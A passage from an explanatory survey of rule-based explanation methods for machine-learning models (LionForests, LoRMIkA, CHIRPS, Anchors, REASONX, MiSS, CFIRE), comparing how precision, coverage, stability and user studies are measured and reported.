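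If more trees remain than necessary, LionForests picks among them at random, so another run might combine the first and third paths and return "if income is at most 850, age is at most 30 and debt is above 5,000, then deny". Both rules are correct, but an applicant who saw both could reasonably wonder which one was the reason for the denial.

The guarantee also assumes that the forest predicts the class that gets the most votes from its trees. Some forests average the trees' probabilities instead, so a few trees that give one class a very high probability can outweigh a majority that only slightly favors another.

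Mylonas and colleagues extend the method to forests that predict several labels at once, such as the kinds of food truck a person visits. In an example with nine trees, between six and eight vote for each of three predicted labels, but only six vote for all three. The method therefore has fewer paths to choose from when it builds a rule for the full set, and that rule tends to be more specific. If fewer than half of the trees vote for the full set, the method has to use the paths of all nine.

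### Mining several rules at once

A decision tree gives each case one path, so a method that reads rules from a tree returns one rule even when another is just as good. *LoRMIkA* (Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Buntine, 2019) can return both. It first selects the training records most similar to the case, with some from each class. It then generates more rows by mixing the values of these neighbours and has the model label all of them. Webb's OPUS search then finds the k best rules. The user chooses k, the ranking measure and the permitted rule length.

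The measures include coverage, precision, lift and leverage. Lift is a rule's precision divided by the share of all rows in the class it predicts. Leverage is another name for weighted relative accuracy. Three rules from the seven-record table, with the labels again treated as a model's outputs, show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Rule | Coverage | Lift | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| If c2, then class 2 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 0.102 |
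| If a1 and c2, then class 2 | 0.29 | 1.75 | 0.122 |
| If b3 and c2, then class 1 | 0.14 | 2.33 | 0.082 |

Each measure ranks a different rule first. Lift favours the smaller class, because a rule with no exceptions has a higher lift when its class is rare. LoRMIkA also uses a significance test to discard rules that could easily be due to chance. With only seven rows, none of these three rules would pass it.

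LoRMIkA sorts its rules into four types, according to whether the case meets the rule's conditions and whether the rule's conclusion matches the model's output for the case. The table gives an example of each type for the case (a1, b3, c2, d1), which the model puts in class 2.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Supports the output | If a1 and c2, then class 2 |
| Contradicts the output | If b3 and c2, then class 1 |
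| Would support the output if the case changed | If b2 and c2, then class 2 |
| Might reverse the output if the case changed | If a1 and c1, then class 1 |

The contradicting rule shows that the evidence is mixed. The last two types need more caution. The fourth rule has no exceptions in the table, but changing c2 to c1 in the case would create a row that isn't in the table, and the model might still put it in class 2.

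Such rules describe the model's predictions and not the causes of a disease, so Rajapaksha and colleagues go too far in suggesting that doctors could use them to decide which of a patient's characteristics to leave alone. The list of rules may also change from one run to the next, because the rows are generated at random.

A method by Takemura and Inoue (2024), which State and colleagues list among the logic-based ways to explain ensembles of trees, also lets users choose the measure. It uses answer set programming, in which the user writes down facts, restrictions and a goal, and a solver finds the selections that fit. The facts are candidate rules from the trees, along with measures such as precision and recall. A user could ask for the rule with the highest recall among those with at most three conditions and a precision of at least 0.9. This controls length directly, but the solver can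 choose only from the candidates it receives, and it finds nothing if none meets the restrictions. A bank could also misuse the choice of measure by trying several and showing applicants whichever rule looks most acceptable.

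## Measuring and comparing rule explanations

Most papers on rule explanations report precision, some measure of breadth, rule length and computing time, but their results are often hard to compare because the same word can refer to different counts over different rows of data.

### One rule, several scores

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 defaulted. Its model outputs "default" for 200 of the 1,000. A rule that predicts default covers 100 applicants. Of these, 70 defaulted, and the model outputs "default" for 95.

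| Measure | Against true labels | Against the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70% | 95% |
| Recall | 23% | 48% |
| Coverage | 10% | 10% |

A paper about classifiers might report a precision of 70% and a recall of 23% for a rule, while a paper about post-hoc explanations might report a precision of 95% and a coverage of 10% for the same rule. Somebody who read both would wrongly think that the second method finds narrower and more precise rules.

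The choice of rows for measuring a rule's precision matters as much as the choice of labels. Held-out rows give a fairer figure than training rows, but a narrow rule may cover none of them, which leaves its precision undefined (0 ÷ 0). Researchers then have to leave the rule out of the average or give it an arbitrary score, and either choice can shift the result. Researchers can instead use altered copies of a case, which are plentiful, but some describe people who couldn't exist.

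Average coverage can also mislead, because it depends on whether we average over rules or over cases. Suppose one rule covers 60% of applicants and ten others cover 4% each, with no overlap. The average over the 11 rules is 9%. The average over applicants, each of whom gets the rule that covers them, is 38%, because most applicants get the broad rule. Most papers on explaining single cases average over cases, so a method that gives nearly everybody the same rule will look very general.

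A rule with no conditions can score high on both precision and coverage. Hatwell and colleagues guard against this with "exclusive coverage", the rule's coverage multiplied by the share of rows from other classes that it leaves out. In their example, 950 of 1,000 rows have the same output as the case. A rule with no conditions has a precision of 95% and a coverage of 100%, but its exclusive coverage is zero because it leaves out none of the other 50 rows. A rule that covers 225 rows, including 25 of those 50, has an exclusive coverage of 22.5% × 0.5, or about 11%.

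### Why the best candidate looks too good

The size of the winner's curse is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a search compares 100 candidate rules, each covering 20 records and each with a true precision of 70%, so their measured precisions differ only by luck. Each rule has a 3.5% chance of being right about at least 18 of its 20 records. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is 1 − 0.965^100, or 97%. The search will therefore almost always find a rule that appears to be at least 90% precise.

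The next table gives the average precision of the best candidate on the records used to choose it.

| Number of candidates | Each covers 20 records | Each covers 200 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 85% | 75% |
| 100 | 93% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 80% |

On new records, the chosen rule has a precision of 70% in every row of the table. Measured precision is inflated much less for broad rules than for narrow ones, which is a good reason to report support next to precision. Real candidates overlap, so their chance errors are partly correlated and the inflation is smaller than in the table for the same number of candidates. But many searches cover far more than 1,000 candidates. The exception-free rules of Peng and colleagues, which dropped from 100% to 79% when checked on a larger table, show that the effect can be large in practice.

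In *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024) avoided this effect by dividing each of 20 datasets into three parts. They trained a model on one part, used its predictions on another to find rules, and tested the rules on the last. They compared Anchors; GLocalX, which merges rules for single cases into a smaller set; and their own method, CEGA, which looks for patterns that many single-case explanations share.

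A method's score can also benefit from luck in the choice of settings. Alkhatib and colleagues tried ten values of one GLocalX setting and reported the best result, which gave GLocalX a small advantage. It still reproduced the models' outputs significantly less well than CEGA and Anchors, which did about equally well. CEGA needed far fewer rules than Anchors. These scores don't show how good any single rule was, because they are for whole collections of rules, which a simple probabilistic classifier combined into one prediction per row.

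### CHIRPS and Anchors on nine datasets

Hatwell and colleagues compared CHIRPS, which builds a rule from conditions that many trees in a forest share, with Anchors and three methods that each learn one list of rules for all cases. They explained one held-out row at a time and scored each rule against the model's outputs on the other held-out rows.

| Dataset | Anchors, precision | Anchors, coverage | CHIRPS, coverage |
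|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (earnings) | 95.3% | 16.1% | 25.1% |
| Bank (marketing) | 94.6% | 29.2% | 52.7% |
| Car | 95.8% | 20.4% | 23.2% |
| Cardio (fetal heart rates) | 94.2% | 8.7% | 42.6% |
| Credit approval | 98.1% | 32.1% | 31.8% |
| German credit | 83.7% | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| Lending | 97.3% | 17.6% | 53.8% |
| Nursery | 96.6% | 13.0% | 14.1% |
| Rcdv (re-arrest) | 83.3% | 2.4% | 3.7% |

CHIRPS's precision was between 91% and 99%, and its rules had wider coverage than the anchors on every dataset except credit approval. Its explanations took from 0.29 seconds on credit approval to 47 seconds on Adult.

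The average precision of the anchors was below their threshold of 0.95 on four datasets, and far below it on German credit and rcdv. This doesn't prove that the anchor search failed to meet its guarantee, because the guarantee covers altered copies and these are real rows. Precision also depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on held-out rows of rcdv and found an average precision between 93.4% and 95.8%, more than ten points higher. They explained three other kinds of model and had balanced the classes, whereas Hatwell and colleagues did not balance them. On Adult, the results of the two papers are within a point of each other.

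The comparison also favours CHIRPS in some ways. Anchors needed numeric features divided into intervals, so Hatwell and colleagues trained a separate forest for it on data in that form. The two methods were therefore explaining different models, and the forest for Anchors was less accurate on several datasets (61% against 66% on rcdv). Hatwell and colleagues also tuned CHIRPS's settings for each dataset but left Anchors at its default threshold.

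They also ranked the methods by corrected precision, which CHIRPS is designed to maximise. CHIRPS scored significantly higher than the runner-up on five datasets and significantly lower than a method called defragTrees on one. Because this measure favours CHIRPS, the difference in coverage is more convincing, particularly on cardio and lending.

DefragTrees also shows why coverage should be reported with a second measure. On German credit, its exclusive coverage was zero, but its coverage was 100% because it found only a default rule with no conditions.

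### REASONX and Anchors on 100 people

State and colleagues compared the two methods on a boosted-tree model's earnings predictions for 100 people in the Adult data. REASONX took its rules from a surrogate tree of limited depth. The table gives results for depth 3.

| Method | Required precision or confidence | People given a rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
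| Anchors | 0.80 | 100 | 1.62 | 88.7% | 23.4% | 0.293 |
| Anchors | 0.90 | 100 | 1.72 | 89.3% | 22.5% | 0.294 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100 | 2.66 | 93.0% | 17.4% | 0.303 |
| REASONX | 0.80 | 81 | 2.98 | 96.4% | 60.7% | 0.015 |
| REASONX | 0.90 | 76 | 2.97 | 97.4% | 64.5% | 0.009 |
| REASONX | 0.95 | 70 | 2.97 | 97.9% | 69.4% | 0.009 |

The averages for REASONX and Anchors cover different sets of people. Anchors had to explain all 100, while REASONX gives no rule when the surrogate is unsure or disagrees with the model, and these are probably the harder cases. REASONX appears to do better on every measure except length, and State and colleagues conclude that its rules are on average more precise and more general. But if the 30 people without a rule at the 0.95 setting had received one with a precision of 80%, REASONX's average precision would have been 92.5%, slightly below that of Anchors.

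A stricter requirement normally makes rules narrower, as it did for Anchors, but REASONX's average coverage rose from 60.7% to 69.4%. State and colleagues attribute the rise to REASONX giving fewer answers. Counting each person without a rule as zero coverage supports this explanation, since the three averages are then nearly constant at 49.2%, 49.0% and 48.6%. These adjusted averages are still about twice the coverage of the anchors.

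However, such wide coverage makes the explanations less personal. The paths of a tree don't overlap, so if the average coverage is 69.4%, one path must cover at least that share of the rows and the others at most 31% between them. At least two-thirds of the people who got a rule therefore got the same one. This is useful to somebody who wants to know how the model treats most people, but less useful to a person who asks what was decisive in their own case.

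A deeper tree leaves fewer people without a rule. At depth 5 and a minimum confidence of 0.8, REASONX gave 92 people a rule, with 4.17 conditions on average. It was also 20 to 30 times as fast as Anchors in most settings, because looking up a path requires no new calls to the model. These times exclude initial set-up, so the speed advantage matters most when a bank uses one tree to explain many cases.

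### MiSS and four other methods on ten datasets

Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, look for the smallest set of features that keeps a model's output the same with at least a set probability. They designed the method for three-dimensional shapes, where a "feature" is a region of the shape, but also tested it on tables. It works as follows:

1. Test each feature on its own.
2. Have a constraint solver propose a set of features. It favours small sets and features that did well in earlier tests.
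3. Keep those features fixed, replace the others at random, and see how often the model's output stays the same.
4. If the set fails, discard it and all its subsets. If it passes, look only for smaller sets.
5. Stop when no sets are left or the time runs out, and return the smallest set that passed.

Step 4 saves a lot of work, but it assumes that fixing an extra feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. This is false in the seven-record table if the records themselves serve as the altered copies. At a threshold of 0.7, c2 passes for class 2 with a precision of 0.75, while "c2 and d1" fails with 0.67. MiSS would still find c2, because it tests single features first. With larger sets, a similar drop in precision could make it discard the best answer. Xing and Lagniez state the assumption and note that their guarantee of finding the smallest set depends on it.

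They compared MiSS with Anchors, LORE and two methods that learn rules from data. MiSS*, a shortened version of MiSS, returns the first set that passes. SkopeRules collects precise rules from many decision trees, and CORELS finds a provably optimal list of rules. The model was always logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature. The averages below are over the ten datasets.

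| Method | Precision | "Coverage" | Datasets with the highest precision | Slowest dataset, seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS | 91.4% | 41.2% | 7 | 0.03 |
| MiSS | 87.3% | 46.3% | 2 | 34.92 |
| MiSS* | 85.7% | 46.6% | 1 | 11.99 |
| Anchors | 85.7% | 48.7% | 0 | 2.23 |
| SkopeRules | 85.1% | 48.5% | 0 | 0.09 |
| LORE | 84.5% | 48.9% | 0 | 0.08 |

MiSS was more precise than Anchors on seven of the ten datasets, but CORELS did better than both on most of them and was never slow. MiSS took longest on a dataset of handwritten digits with 64 features, and less than a second on the others.

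Xing and Lagniez use "coverage" in an unusual sense. They draw random sets of features and count how many contain all the features in the explanation, without using any rows or feature values. In their experiments on shapes, each feature had a 50% chance of being in a random set. If the same was true for tables, an explanation with one feature would score 50%, one with two 25%, and one with three 12.5%. Nearly all the figures for Anchors and LORE are close to 50%, so most of their explanations probably had a single feature.

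On this reading, part of CORELS's lead comes from longer explanations. On a breast cancer dataset, CORELS had 91.4% precision and 39.0% coverage, while Anchors had 85.9% and 51.1%. On a wine dataset, though, CORELS was almost nine points more precise than Anchors at about the same coverage, a difference that longer explanations don't account for.

Some of the precision figures may also be high because the model predicts one class most of the time. All six methods scored at least 98% on a bank dataset. In the bank data that Hatwell and colleagues used, 89% of rows belong to one class, and a model trained on data like that could keep predicting the common class whichever feature an explanation fixes. Xing and Lagniez don't report the precision of an explanation with no features, which would show how much the chosen features add.

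LORE and SkopeRules have identical precision and coverage, to two decimal places, on eight of the ten datasets. Because the two methods work quite differently, it is more likely that the versions in this test chose the same features than that the results match by coincidence. Researchers often have to adapt competing methods to their own set-up, and the adapted versions may not represent the originals well.

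### PIC and the post-hoc methods

He et al. (2023) compared PIC with other classifiers but not with Anchors or LORE. Comparing it with those two methods isn't straightforward, because PIC has no separate model to explain.

One way around this is to treat PIC as the model. Anchors and LORE could then explain PIC's predictions, and researchers could score all three kinds of rule against PIC's outputs on held-out rows. PIC's own rules wouldn't necessarily score highest. Its rule for one applicant may also cover a second applicant for whom PIC finds a different rule, possibly one that predicts the opposite class. The first rule is still the whole basis of the first prediction, but it could be a poor guide to PIC's predictions for other applicants. Researchers would still need a separate test against true labels to establish whether PIC predicts well.

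### Does the same case get the same rule?

An explanation is stable over repeated runs if the method gives the same rule for a case each time, with the model and data unchanged. It is stable under small changes if a slightly different case with the same model output gets the same or a very similar rule.

"Very similar" needs a measure. In an earlier example, LionForests could give the 22-year-old clerk either of two rules:

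- If income is at most 900, age is at most 30 and job is clerk, then deny.
- If income is at most 850, age is at most 30 and debt is above 5,000, then deny.

The rules use four features between them and share two, so their feature overlap is 50%. Only the age condition is identical, so their overlap by exact conditions is one in five, or 20%. Overlap can also be measured by the rows the rules cover. If one rule covers 60 rows, the other covers 50 and they have 20 in common, the overlap is 20 out of 90, or 22%. Row overlap is the best guide to whether the rules amount to the same statement about people, while feature overlap is closer to what an applicant would notice.

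Methods that draw random rows can accept a rule in one run and reject it in another when its precision is close to the threshold. Suppose a method accepts a rule if at least 85% of 500 altered copies keep the model's output. A rule with a true precision of 84% should fail, but it will pass in about three runs out of ten. MiSS falls back on a test like this for shapes when its confidence limits are still inconclusive after 500 samples. More samples reduce the problem, but a rule close enough to the threshold can still get different results.

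PIC has no random step, so it returns the same rule every time as long as it breaks ties in the same way. It can still be sensitive to small changes in a case. If the intervals for income meet at 40,000, an applicant who earns 39,999 and one who earns 40,001 can't share any condition on income. Some sensitivity is right because the model may treat the two applicants differently, so a fair test should compare the change in the rule with the change in the model's behaviour nearby. A method can also be perfectly stable but uninformative, for example if it gives everybody the rule with no conditions.

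These comparisons rarely measure either kind of stability directly. Xing and Lagniez list stability among the qualities they set out to measure, but they report results only for precision, coverage and time. Hatwell and colleagues report a "stability" score that measures neither kind. However, they cite evidence that explanations based on random sampling vary a lot between similar cases, and they recommend checking whether repeated trials select the same features.

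A related measurement shows how much an explanation can depend on a choice the reader never sees. CFIRE, a method for describing a whole model with rules, uses feature scores to find which features matter for each case, then looks for combinations that recur. It builds the rules for each class separately, so rules for different classes may cover the same row. When they do, CFIRE uses the rule that was most accurate on the rows it was built from. In *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) applied CFIRE to 700 small neural networks, 50 for each of 14 tasks, with three different ways of scoring features. They counted the held-out rows covered by rules for more than one class.

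| Task | With SHAP scores | With LIME scores | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heloc (home-equity credit) | 79.3% | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 88.4% | 32.1% | 15.2% |
| Spambase (e-mail) | 49.0% | 6.8% | 34.7% |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 37% | 23% | 23% |

The networks were the same in all three columns, so the differences come from the explanation method. Four in five credit applicants received conflicting rules under one scoring method, compared with fewer than one in three under the others. The rules matched the networks' outputs almost equally well in all three cases, with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.87, so comparing fidelity alone would not have shown this difference.

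These conflicts are far more common than those Siala and colleagues found between anchors, which affected less than 10% of pairs of rules. But Müller and colleagues count rows rather than pairs, and one pair of broad rules can put a large share of the rows in conflict.

Many of the conflicts were avoidable. Müller and colleagues removed rules that CFIRE never used to predict the rows it was built from, which reduced conflicts by 5% to 21%, depending on the scoring method. They then removed rarely used rules, as long as accuracy on those rows stayed within 5% of its original level. This reduced conflicts by 32% to 47% and the number of rules by 31% to 45%, while the F1 score on new rows fell by less than 0.1%.

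### What readers can do with a rule

None of the measures so far involves a reader, but Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For tables, they used models trained on the Adult and rcdv datasets. Each student looked through ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, then a second. Before the first explanation and after each one, the student tried to predict the model's output for ten new people. The researchers told students to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Students who saw anchors for one dataset saw LIME's feature scores for the other, so if the groups were equal in size, each result with an explanation comes from 13 people.

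The next table gives the results. The column "Right, of all questions" multiplies the two columns before it.

| Dataset | Explanations seen | Questions answered | Right when answered | Right, of all questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 80% | 55% | 44% | 30 |
| Adult | One from LIME | 89% | 68% | 61% | 29 |
| Adult | One anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% | 13 |
| Adult | Two from LIME | 79% | 90% | 71% | 38 |
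| Adult | Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 54% | 11 |
| Rcdv | None | 64% | 83% | 53% | 36 |
| Rcdv | One from LIME | 55% | 98% | 54% | 25 |
| Rcdv | One anchor | 25% | 98% | 24% | 14 |
| Rcdv | Two from LIME | 63% | 73% | 46% | 24 |
| Rcdv | Two anchors | 45% | 96% | 43% | 19 |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors let people predict a model's behavior more precisely and with less effort. Students with anchors were faster in every comparison, which supports the claim about effort. They were also more precise on the questions they chose to answer. Over all questions, however, students with LIME explanations gave more correct answers than students with anchors in all four comparisons, and on rcdv, students with anchors gave fewer correct answers than they had with no explanation.

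The anchors mostly stopped people from guessing. With one explanation on Adult, students who saw LIME scores got 28% of all questions wrong, and students who saw an anchor got none wrong. With two explanations on the same data, both groups got about 8% wrong. Not guessing is useful when a wrong answer could do harm, for example when an auditor has to decide whether a model is safe to use. When a best guess is better than no answer, feature scores did better in this study.

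The students also answered more questions than a typical anchor would cover. In a simulation by the same researchers, a single anchor covered 8% to 11% of new rows on Adult and 1% to 7% on rcdv. After seeing one anchor, the students answered 43% of the questions on Adult and 25% on rcdv, nearly all correctly. Either the researchers showed them unusually broad anchors, or the students relied partly on the ten predictions they had seen and on their own sense of who earns a high salary. We can't tell from the study how much they learned from the rule and how much they already knew.

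In a poll afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME but had been more precise with anchors. The poll measured preference and confidence, and the ten questions measured how well students could predict the model. Neither fully tests understanding, because a student can predict an output correctly for the wrong reason.

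A study of decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, used questions closer to such a test. Its 47 participants, students on a data mining course, read about some of a patient's symptoms and judged whether these were enough to be certain of a particular disease. They also described in their own words the patients whom the rules assign to that disease. To answer well, a reader has to know both what the rules determine and what they don't. The rules in that study were the classifier, so understanding them meant understanding the model. With a post-hoc rule, a reader could answer every such question correctly and still be wrong about the model.

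The shortest rule may also not be the best one for readers. Xing and Lagniez take the usual view that users generally prefer concise explanations. The usual kind of rule contains just enough conditions to tell one class from another. A characteristic rule instead lists what members of a class have in common, such as "people who default mostly have low income, high debt and no savings". Johannes Fürnkranz accepts that the usual kind is easier to read but argues that characteristic rules are "often more interpretable", a position that Alkhatib and colleagues adopt.

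The two kinds of rule also need different measures. For the same set of conditions, the share of defaulters who meet them all is the confidence of the characteristic rule and the recall of the usual rule. "If bankrupt last year, then default" might have a precision of 95% and a recall of 2%, which would make it an excellent rule of the usual kind but a very poor description of people who default.

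Alkhatib and colleagues tested how well characteristic rules reproduce a model's outputs, but not whether people understand them better. State and colleagues likewise leave testing REASONX with experts and lay users to future work. Rejected loan applicants may well read a rule differently from students of machine learning. They have more at stake, and they may accept a longer rule because it mentions more of their circumstances, even if the extra conditions had no effect on the model's output.
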